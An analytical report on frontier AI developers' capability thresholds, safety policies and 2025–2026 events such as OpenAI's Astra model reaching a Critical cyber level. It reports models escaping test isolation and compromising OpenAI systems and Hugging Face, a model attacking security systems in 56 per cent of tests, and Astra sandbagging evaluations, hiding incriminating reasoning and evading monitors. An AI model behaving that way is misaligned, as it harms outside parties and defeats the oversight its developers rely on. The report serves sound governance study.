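Google also allows for progress between one full assessment and the next. Its "alert thresholds" should give warning if a model could reach a critical level before Google assesses it again. Suppose the critical level corresponds to a score of 80 on some test, models gain 4 points a month, and assessments are three months apart. If attackers might also get 5 points more out of a model than Google's testers can, the alert threshold should be

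80 − (4 × 3) − 5 = 63

If progress doubled to 8 points a month, the alert threshold would have to fall to 51. Google says it may lower its alert thresholds or test more often when progress speeds up. It may also reset an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if staff find that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. Resetting it is sensible if the analysis is sound, but a flawed analysis can justify taking too much risk, as happened when NASA repeatedly accepted more damage to the Shuttle's O-rings.

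Anthropic's policy used to specify more of this in numbers. It called for a sixfold buffer between a model and the next threshold, and for using 1 per cent of computing power to draw out a model's abilities. Anthropic dropped both figures in October 2024 because testing methods changed quickly and the science could not support a precise buffer. Staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Such an argument can reflect the latest evidence, whereas a fixed number may soon be wrong. But outsiders can check a number easily and need much more expertise to check an argument.

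### Deciding that a model has crossed

At OpenAI, test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper study. It also considers how good the tests were and any other evidence, so the scores do not automatically determine its decision.

Under the Preparedness Framework, the group may conclude that a model is below High if its automated scores stay under the marks OpenAI set. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements, describes a more cautious practice for unclear evidence. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model was, even without direct evidence that the model had the ability. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)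 that it had done this with a model called Astra, and later concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

This practice suits the tests companies have. A model that cannot answer basic questions about growing bacteria is unlikely to coach a novice through making a weapon, so failing an easy test is good evidence that the ability is absent. Passing is much weaker evidence that the ability is present, because answering questions is easier than guiding someone through months of laboratory work. As models pass the easy tests, the company has to build harder ones or apply the safeguards anyway, so the developer bears the burden of the uncertainty instead of the public.

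Once the group judges that a model has a High ability, the model needs safeguards regardless of the probability of harm, even if everyone at OpenAI doubts that any user will attempt an attack. The group does consider the probability that the model has the ability. Nobody can rule that out with certainty, so the group has to decide how much doubt to tolerate, and OpenAI gives no figure for this.

### When the threshold is a rate of progress

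AI research is harder to handle this way, because part of the evidence is what has already happened inside the company. One of Google's critical levels applies when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. OpenAI's Critical level applies if the company has an AI agent that is better at research than any human scientist, or if its models improve by a generation in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and keep doing so for several months.

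A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if the pace of progress doubles, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to increase further.

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, which multiplies effective computing power by nine. At double the pace, it would grow in a year by a factor of

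(3 × 3)² = 81

and not 18, because the second year's growth multiplies the first.

In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold applies to the overall pace of progress. If AI made research much faster but other sources of progress ran out, leaving the overall pace unchanged, the company would not count the threshold as crossed. It reasons that the trend might then continue without speeding up. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

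A rate that the company measures over several months gives no safety margin, because the acceleration is well under way before anyone can confirm it. Anthropic partly allows for this by counting expected doublings as well as observed ones, and OpenAI's research-agent test could give an earlier warning. Google can also use evaluations of research ability. Companies need to rely mainly on these earlier signs if safeguards are to be ready in time.

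### What becomes compulsory

When a model reaches OpenAI's High level, the company must have security controls in place during development and safeguards against misuse before release. For cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using the model widely inside the company. At the Critical level, OpenAI needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The 2025 framework does not specify those safeguards, and it requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified an adequate standard.

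A halt is a strong default, but it leaves developers to write the conditions for restarting when the pressure to restart is greatest. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, gives early guidelines on the evidence the company should have before continuing a large training run. OpenAI was then still working on a framework to formalize them.

Google separates protection against theft from protection against misuse. For each critical level, it recommends a level of security for the model's weights, on a scale from the research institute RAND. It recommends a fairly modest level for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, because it thinks the groups that would gain most from that help probably couldn't steal the model. It recommends a much higher level for a model that could automate the work of any of Google's own AI research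 teams.

Safeguards against misuse can include training the model to refuse harmful requests, checking users' identities and monitoring what they do. When a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google requires such safeguards before a public release but not before further development. Google can also accept weaker security than it recommends, for instance if it judges that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

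Anthropic's table lists what the company plans to do alongside what it thinks every developer should do. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic will keep at least its current protections, which include automatic filters on dangerous requests and rewards for people who find ways around them. It expects these protections to meet the industry standard but does not guarantee it. For automated research, Anthropic thinks every developer should have protection against attackers backed by the most powerful states, and even against the developer's own chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to research stronger security, log all critical development work and publish its findings.

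Crossing a threshold no longer commits Anthropic to doing everything it thinks is necessary. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped the unconditional form of that promise in a 2026 rewrite.

### Accepting the risk that is left

Someone still has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on how each route to severe harm could still succeed, then recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the decision and then inform the board. The two officials must also explain why the benefits justify the risk. Google leaves the decision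 to "the appropriate governance function".

Google first considers likelihood when it decides whether to release a model that has crossed a misuse threshold. It will release the model if safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of harm to an acceptable level. To judge this, staff may consider how easily attackers could get around the safeguards, how many people will have access, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. A low rate of past attempts can justify weaker safeguards, which is reasonable for common offences such as fraud. For a rare attack, though, a few years without an attempt is weak evidence that the risk is low, as were the 24 safe Shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster.

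Competitors' models can also affect what safeguards a developer requires. Google may take into account that another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since Google's release would then add little risk. OpenAI can relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic needs explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, if an argument of this kind plays a major role in its decision.

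OpenAI and Google thus use fixed baselines for their weapons thresholds but a moving one when they accept the remaining risk. Ziosi and colleagues warn that many small additions can raise total risk, and their warning applies to this step. OpenAI's conditions slow such a decline in safety but may not stop it, because each company could stay slightly safer than the least careful one while all of them become less safe.

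### Developers with other rules

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the safety policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies had capability thresholds: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The other three, from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, did not.

NVIDIA uses probability-weighted ranking, multiplying scores for likelihood, severity and observability. Cohere focuses on harms in particular uses of its models, such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. Naver covers loss of control and misuse, and sets conditions for halting a release but no capability thresholds.

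A threshold is of little use without good tests and a commitment to stop, and METR recorded each of these separately. Magic and xAI had thresholds but no stated plan to draw out a model's full abilities in testing. Amazon and xAI had no conditions for halting development, and Magic had none for halting a release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft were the six companies of the twelve with all four elements. METR recorded only whether each element was present, and its comparison predates Anthropic's rewrite.

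To set its thresholds, Meta first lists catastrophic outcomes, such as a fully automated break-in at a company that follows the best security practices. For each outcome, it writes threat scenarios that describe what an attacker would have to achieve. If a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk, the model is at the critical level and Meta stops developing it. The lower levels, high and moderate, depend on how much the model helps towards a scenario.

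This approach ties every threshold to a specific disaster, so staff cannot escalate over a high test score that would not contribute to one. But the word "uniquely" makes the requirement hard to meet, because if two companies' models could each enable the same attack, both companies could argue that theirs was not unique. OpenAI based its own five conditions partly on Meta's framework, but its "net new" condition avoids this problem by comparing the model with older tools.

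### Ability is only part of the risk

Koessler and colleagues object that a model's abilities don't reflect the number or skill of attackers. This objection matters most for models just below a threshold. If a model has reached none of the capability levels in Google's framework, Google considers its risk acceptable and doesn't go on to assess its users or safeguards.

Suppose model A is just below a weapons threshold and has 100 million users. One hundred of them want to make a weapon, and the model raises each one's chance of success by one in 100,000. Model B is just above the threshold, and only 50 vetted laboratories can use it. There is one chance in 1,000 that they employ someone who wants to make a weapon, and the model would raise that person's chance of success by one in 1,000. The added chance of an attack is about

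model A: 100 × 1/100,000 = 1/1,000

model B: 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Model A is 1,000 times as dangerous, but only model B triggers safeguards.

Developers partly address the limits of capability thresholds. Google's tracked levels set a lower threshold, so fewer dangerous models fall below it. OpenAI reassesses an existing model before a major change in how people can use it, such as publishing its weights. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage by AI systems depends on use as well as ability, applying only to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets.

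Separating ability from likelihood also makes an assessment harder to skew. The figures for model A depend on how many users want to make a weapon, which nobody knows, so a company under pressure to release the model could assume ten, or even one, instead of 100. It has less room to argue about whether a model can guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. Capability thresholds are therefore worth keeping as triggers, provided that companies set them low enough that the risk from a widely used model just below the threshold is tolerable.

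### Dangers nobody listed

Thresholds miss dangers that no test measures, and Ziosi and colleagues give the example of harm to fundamental rights. Thresholds also miss any kind of catastrophe that no one has thought of.

The first version of OpenAI's framework (2023) included a process for identifying unknown risks, and the 2025 version provides for periodic reviews of the tracked categories and the research list. Google says that it continues to look for other areas of severe risk and may add tracked levels for them as its analysis of possible threats develops. These efforts help only if they lead to new thresholds before a model acquires the relevant ability.

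Reviews can also remove a danger from the list, as OpenAI's did with persuasion. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects to that decision. It accepts that society has to deal with many of the milder risks, but argues that society could not cope with a model at the Critical level of the 2023 framework. On this view, a developer should track a danger long before it becomes a problem. OpenAI says it handles persuasion in other ways, such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations. These measures may well catch ordinary abuse, but they do not commit OpenAI to hold back a model because of what it can do.

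Severity-first escalation could fill part of this gap. A danger needs only a credible path to catastrophe to enter the register, so staff can escalate it years before anyone has a test for it.

### Tests that miss an ability

Even a careful test can understate what a model can do. Testers have limited time, attackers may find better methods after release, and a model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it. Anthropic warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

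If a model holds back during testing, OpenAI's framework suggests either finding a way to bring out its real performance or assuming a cautious upper bound. OpenAI also acts when it cannot rule an ability out. Together, these practices are a reasonable answer to the problem, but they cause false alarms. A company that applies expensive safeguards to several harmless models will be tempted to demand stronger evidence next time. The practices also fail if testers wrongly believe they have ruled the ability out.

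### How much risk is acceptable

The frameworks are least specific about the final decision. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Google's must bring it to "an acceptable level", and Anthropic wants developers to make "a strong argument". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, says the 2025 version is better organised than the first, but that its sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance. It concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

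xAI does give a number. It will deploy a model only if the model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This limits how often the safeguards fail, and says little about how much harm a failure could do. It may also be less strict than it sounds. If every rephrased question had an independent one-in-20 chance of getting an answer, an attacker who tried 14 times would succeed with a probability of

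1 − (19/20)¹⁴ ≈ 51 per cent

Google defends its vaguer wording by saying that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing, so some of the analysis has to be subjective. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good argument for safety, and thinks that outside bodies should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

A company can say how much risk it would accept before it knows how much a model poses. Uncertainty is a good reason not to claim a precise estimate of risk, but a weaker reason not to state a limit. Without a stated limit, the executives who want to release a model also decide, each time, how much risk is acceptable.

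## Capability thresholds in use, 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have both had models at or near one of their capability thresholds. Both companies have added safeguards before proving that a model had the dangerous ability, because their tests could no longer rule it out. Thresholds had less influence on when work stopped. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after a security incident with a different model, and Anthropic chose to delay its next model in November 2026 although no incident had prompted it.

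### Anthropic's weapons safeguards

Until 2026, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. When a model crossed a capability threshold, the company had to move to a stricter level, with more protection against misuse and theft of the model's weights. The ASL-3 rules on misuse dealt mainly with chemical and biological weapons, and with attackers with fairly modest resources and expertise.

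Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for biological weapons. The following February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models knew enough biology to pass most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. Passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, especially because more powerful models exist by the time such long studies finish.

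The company had outlined the safeguards in October 2024 in a non-binding plan, which is on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). Staff would vet customers who needed looser protections. Automatic filters would scan each request and each answer, updating their score as the model wrote. Slower, more thorough checks would follow, and a rapid-response process would deal with newly discovered ways around the filters.

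Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better filters, and that it found it could meet ASL-3 at reasonable cost. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible, because without a rule managers could easily have waited for the laboratory results. OpenAI also strengthened its safeguards in June 2025, when its models were approaching its High threshold for biology.

On 14 May 2025, in the same month that it activated ASL-3, Anthropic made part of the standard easier to meet. It changed a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or any insider compromised by a state. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it shows that a company can weaken the safeguards a capability threshold requires without changing the threshold.

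### Claude Opus 4.6 and the AI research threshold

In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels. The lower one, AI R&D-4, covered models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, the company had to identify the most pressing ways the model might pursue harmful goals of its own and explain how it had reduced those risks.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

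With biological weapons, Anthropic had treated this kind of doubt as a reason to apply the safeguards. Here it judged that the model was below the threshold, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

That promise relies on a simpler test than the threshold does. Ordinary benchmarks can usually show whether a new model is clearly better than an old one, but they are much less useful for showing whether it could replace a junior researcher, whose work includes many tasks that nobody has turned into a test. A comparison with the previous model will trigger many unnecessary reports, but these are far less disruptive than an unnecessary halt.

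### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so staff built another test from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than Sol on this test too, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

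In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It turned an ordinary user's access to a well-protected operating system into full control.

This evidence is much stronger than what Anthropic had for biology. Testers can run a cyberattack on their own computers and see whether it works, but they cannot let someone finish a biological weapon to measure how much a model helped. OpenAI moved from doubt to a firm conclusion in 25 days, whereas Anthropic still described its biological evidence as ambiguous nine months after it activated ASL-3. Even so, OpenAI had to use judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" well-protected critical systems and testers can only try a model on some of them.

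### Steps after the threshold and steps after the Hugging Face incident

Another event that summer makes it harder to tell how much the threshold achieved. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, other OpenAI models got past the controls isolating them during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved.

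OpenAI's posts from August and September connect its responses with the two events as follows.

| What OpenAI did | What led to it |
|---|---|
| Stopped running frontier models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | Incident |
| Paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's | Mainly the incident |
| Held back its largest planned training run until 28 August | Both |
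| Monitored all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol | Both |
| Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements | Threshold |
| Monitored every use of Astra with tools | Threshold |
| Strengthened protections and limited access before Astra's release | Mainly the threshold |

OpenAI has described its two-week pause in different ways. On 18 August, it attributed its slower pace to the incident, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its research. On 1 September, it said the pause followed the incident and gave the company time to harden its training systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune also reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over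 safety concerns.

The September account is more specific and fits what OpenAI did during the pause, which was to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. The threshold therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole pause.

The threshold's effect on monitoring is clearer. OpenAI already required monitoring when it trained or evaluated its strongest models with tools. On 7 August, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

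### Danger before the trigger

The Hugging Face incident shows that a model can do damage before a company knows which threshold the model has reached. The models in the incident attacked outside systems during the kind of test a company uses to decide whether to apply stronger safeguards. They had not triggered the safeguards that a Critical rating requires during development, because Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical.

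Testers had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, as a good capability test requires. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident. If so, the weak point was the test environment. A company needs to contain a model as though it already has the ability being tested, because the model may use that ability before the results arrive.

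After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic found evidence that its models had also broken into real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

Severity-first escalation does not require a test result, so staff using it could have raised this hazard with senior managers earlier. They would have had to consider how bad an attack by an escaped model could credibly become, as well as the likely effects of the first attack.

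### The decision to release Astra

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first said it could not rule out a Critical ability. It had concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. It considered both that someone could use Astra for an attack and that Astra could attack a system without permission.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests to limit misuse. In a test using attempts to get around safety training, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Attackers can keep trying, so refusals alone would not be enough. OpenAI also uses filters, applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

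To check the model's own behaviour, staff built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. They gave models extremely hard tasks and the opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to do this in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did.

This result is encouraging, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage at testers' request.

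OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which staff told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. This is reasonable evidence about how Astra normally behaves, but weaker evidence that monitoring would work as a backup, which matters most if safety training has failed. A model that had learned to hide harmful behaviour might use the same abilities it showed in these tests.

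### How much did OpenAI halt?

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI took the narrower step of pausing only the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

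A partial halt can be sensible. Evaluating a model in a secure, isolated environment is much less dangerous than giving it internet access, and the company needs some evaluations to find out how dangerous the model is. But OpenAI was writing the requirements in the same weeks it was trying to meet them. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra had crossed the threshold. By the time of the announcement, it had already concluded that the safeguards were good enough for release.

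OpenAI may have been right about those safeguards, but outsiders had no earlier standard to compare them with. A company could provide such a standard by specifying safeguards for the next threshold while its models are still well below it.

OpenAI's preparedness team assesses these dangers. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

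### The promised new framework

On 18 August, OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training and release. Axios noted that models were by then approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds and that most of the framework dated from 2023.

OpenAI has since published parts of a new approach, starting in September with guidelines on evidence for continuing a large training run. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, organises safeguards by stage. During research, the company contains models in isolated environments. When staff start using a model internally, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, it adds protection against misuse and misbehaviour on a larger scale.

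Organising safeguards this way addresses the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed, because containment during research can begin before there is a capability result. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework itself by early December 2026, three months after the release of the first Critical model, so the promised rewrite seems unfinished.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

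Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, two weeks after its statement about Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it did so because its evidence about dangerous abilities was often ambiguous, governments were doing little, and one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone.

Under its original policy, Anthropic hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade other developers and governments to require safeguards too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and laws in California and New York later drew on some of the same principles. But ambiguous test results were a weak argument for joint action, and US politics had shifted towards prioritising competitiveness and economic growth.

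Anthropic had also left the safeguards above ASL-3 largely undefined, expecting to work them out as models improved. Some of these safeguards may be impossible without outside help. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

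The rewrite introduced the split between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry. The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists nonbinding safety goals, and publicly grades its own progress on them. One goal was to start ambitious research projects on information security. In April, Anthropic announced that it had started them and replaced the goal with more detailed ones.

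The company must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining what its models can do, how they could cause harm, which safeguards are in place and how much risk there is overall. It must also explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk, and describe any gap between Anthropic's safeguards and its recommendations for the industry. Outside experts must review the reports in certain circumstances, although Anthropic's models did not yet require this in February.

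If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision. An April revision gave the Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

### What the rewrite gave up

GovAI noted that the rewrite dropped Anthropic's unconditional promise to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready. The objection is that such a promise matters most when it becomes hard to keep, and Anthropic removed it before its models reached the levels where the safeguards might be impossible.

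*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises the broader strategy behind Anthropic's policies. Anthropic argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top" by adopting good safety practices and encouraging competitors to copy them. Mowshowitz replies that this also encourages everyone to build more powerful AI faster. Mowshowitz believes that even the best practices in the race are still far from adequate, in which case better practices do not justify the extra speed.

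It made sense for Anthropic to stop promising security that no company can provide alone, although it could have kept the promise to pause when it lacked that security. Ambiguous evidence is a weaker reason for the rewrite. With ASL-3, the company had already acted on ambiguous evidence by applying safeguards when it could not rule out an ability. Ambiguity made it harder to persuade others, but Anthropic could still follow its own rule.

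### From a trigger towards weighing

Crossing a threshold under the old policy raised the fairly narrow question of whether the required safeguards were in place. Under the new policy, executives decide whether the whole argument for proceeding, including the benefits, is good enough. This lets them consider more evidence, but it also gives them more ways to justify continuing.

Anthropic has moved further from its old rule for some dangers than for others. It still plans to keep at least its existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons, so much of the old rule remains there. For the most capable future models, it has moved most of the way towards weighing, because the safeguards it plans for itself can be weaker than those it recommends for the industry.

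The threshold for AI research also became higher. AI R&D-4 concerned whether a model could automate entry-level work, while the new threshold concerns whether AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of progress. A model close to the old threshold could be some distance from the new one. But Risk Reports cover all the models Anthropic has deployed, so the company no longer has to decide that a model has crossed a threshold before publishing an account of that model's dangers.

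The marginal-risk rule is a form of escalation, but the kind of argument triggers it, not the severity of the harm. It should make executives more careful about pointing to competitors. It does not stop many small increases from adding up. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is one in 1,000 a year, and each of ten releases across the industry raises it by a tenth. The chance becomes

1/1,000 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6/1,000

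No single release adds much risk, but together the releases more than double it. The board and the Trust would need to see the total risk as well as the increase from the release under review.

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between February and July. Some changes strengthened oversight, and others clarified or altered thresholds. Anthropic publishes a log of the changes, which helps outsiders notice if the company moves a threshold just as a model approaches it, although they cannot prevent it from doing so.

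### Anthropic delays a model

Later in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, began to argue that developers needed to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026).

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation: the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and better security for the model's weights, and was not responding to an incident or a credible concern about one. Amodei called the delay substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

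Anthropic is also introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

OpenAI's August pauses followed an attack and a worrying test result. Anthropic acted without either, having clarified in April that it could pause development even when its policy did not require it. Acting early helps because a company that waits may learn of a danger by being harmed, as the Hugging Face incident showed. But a voluntary delay depends on the people in charge, who could choose differently next time.

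Amodei does not think voluntary action is enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and outside evaluators working inside AI companies. The legislation would also control the pace of AI development and limit how fast AI could improve itself. But Amodei considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

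### Thresholds shared between developers

On the same day as Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits together. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman present the proposal, in *People must remain in control of the future*, as a starting point for shared safety standards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before each step up.

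Shared thresholds would address one of the problems that led Anthropic to rewrite its policy. A developer that pauses alone may lose ground to competitors, but if every developer has to meet the same requirement, each has less to lose by complying. Shared thresholds work only if the main competitors join and outsiders can check the results.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity as one measure of progress. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct pieces of text probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

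perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If the probability rises to one in four, perplexity falls to 4. A lower perplexity therefore means better predictions.

Developers could compute perplexity easily, and it would leave less room for argument than the question of whether a model gives "meaningful" help to a novice. They would have to use the same text, keep it out of their training data, and allow for differences in how their models divide text into pieces. But perplexity does not identify a particular danger. Two models could predict text equally well while only one had learned to carry out cyberattacks. Reinforcement learning, which OpenAI paused in August, can make a model better at such tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

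Perplexity would therefore work better as a first filter than as a replacement for tests of specific abilities, like the training-compute thresholds that Koessler and colleagues discuss. OpenAI would use it alongside other tests, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the OpenAI post, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh if developers agree on definite thresholds and let someone else check the evidence, but it would be fair if the limits kept moving as models improved and each company judged its own safeguards.

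OpenAI wants the first shared check to cover how well people can monitor a model, according to the same news summary, but it has not said where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass. Astra would make a useful test case because OpenAI released it after finding that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

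## Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so researchers have tried to estimate the likelihood of one by modelling how attacks happen and by asking experts and skilled forecasters. These methods give rough but usable figures for cybercrime, which causes measurable losses every year. For a large human-caused epidemic, informed estimates differ by a factor of 200 or more, which is enough to move the risk from the bottom of a risk register to the top.

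### Stating a limit first

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they limit harm itself, rather than abilities that only make harm possible. A company can also use one unit, such as expected deaths, for every kind of risk. Without a common unit, it could set strict capability thresholds for cyberattacks and lax ones for biology and not notice.

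The drawback is that someone has to estimate the risk. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on who wants to carry out an attack. A company that needs a low estimate to release a model also has a reason to produce one. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of an attack to different assessors, which makes it harder for any of them to aim for a convenient total.

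In one method for setting a capability threshold, a company states how much risk it would accept, maps the routes from a model's abilities to harm, and works out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the threshold, so the company bases decisions about each new model on tests rather than a fresh estimate of risk. If the company also estimates the risk directly and the result is above the limit, it might have to tell its board or run more tests, but it would not base its decision on that estimate alone.

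Other industries offer little guidance on where the limit should be. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, describe a procedure for applying a stated risk limit. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, such as a 10 per cent chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then chooses a risk indicator, such as a score on a hacking test, and a control indicator, such as the share of attacks that its safeguards stop.

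Any two of these determine the third. Suppose a model with a certain hacking score would, without safeguards, create a 40 per cent yearly chance of such damage. To stay within the tolerance, the safeguards must stop at least

1 − 10/40 = 75 per cent

of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If the next model's score implies an 80 per cent chance, the safeguards must stop 87.5 per cent. A developer that cannot achieve this has to put development on hold until it can.

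The framework supplies the stated limit that most company policies lack. But someone still has to work out that a given hacking score means, say, a 40 per cent chance of damage. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts, so the procedure is only as reliable as the experts' estimates.

### A formula for cyberattacks

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, attempted a full calculation for cybercrime. For each route that attackers can take, they multiply three quantities:

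expected harm per year = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The harm that AI adds is the total with AI minus the total without it, summed over the routes:

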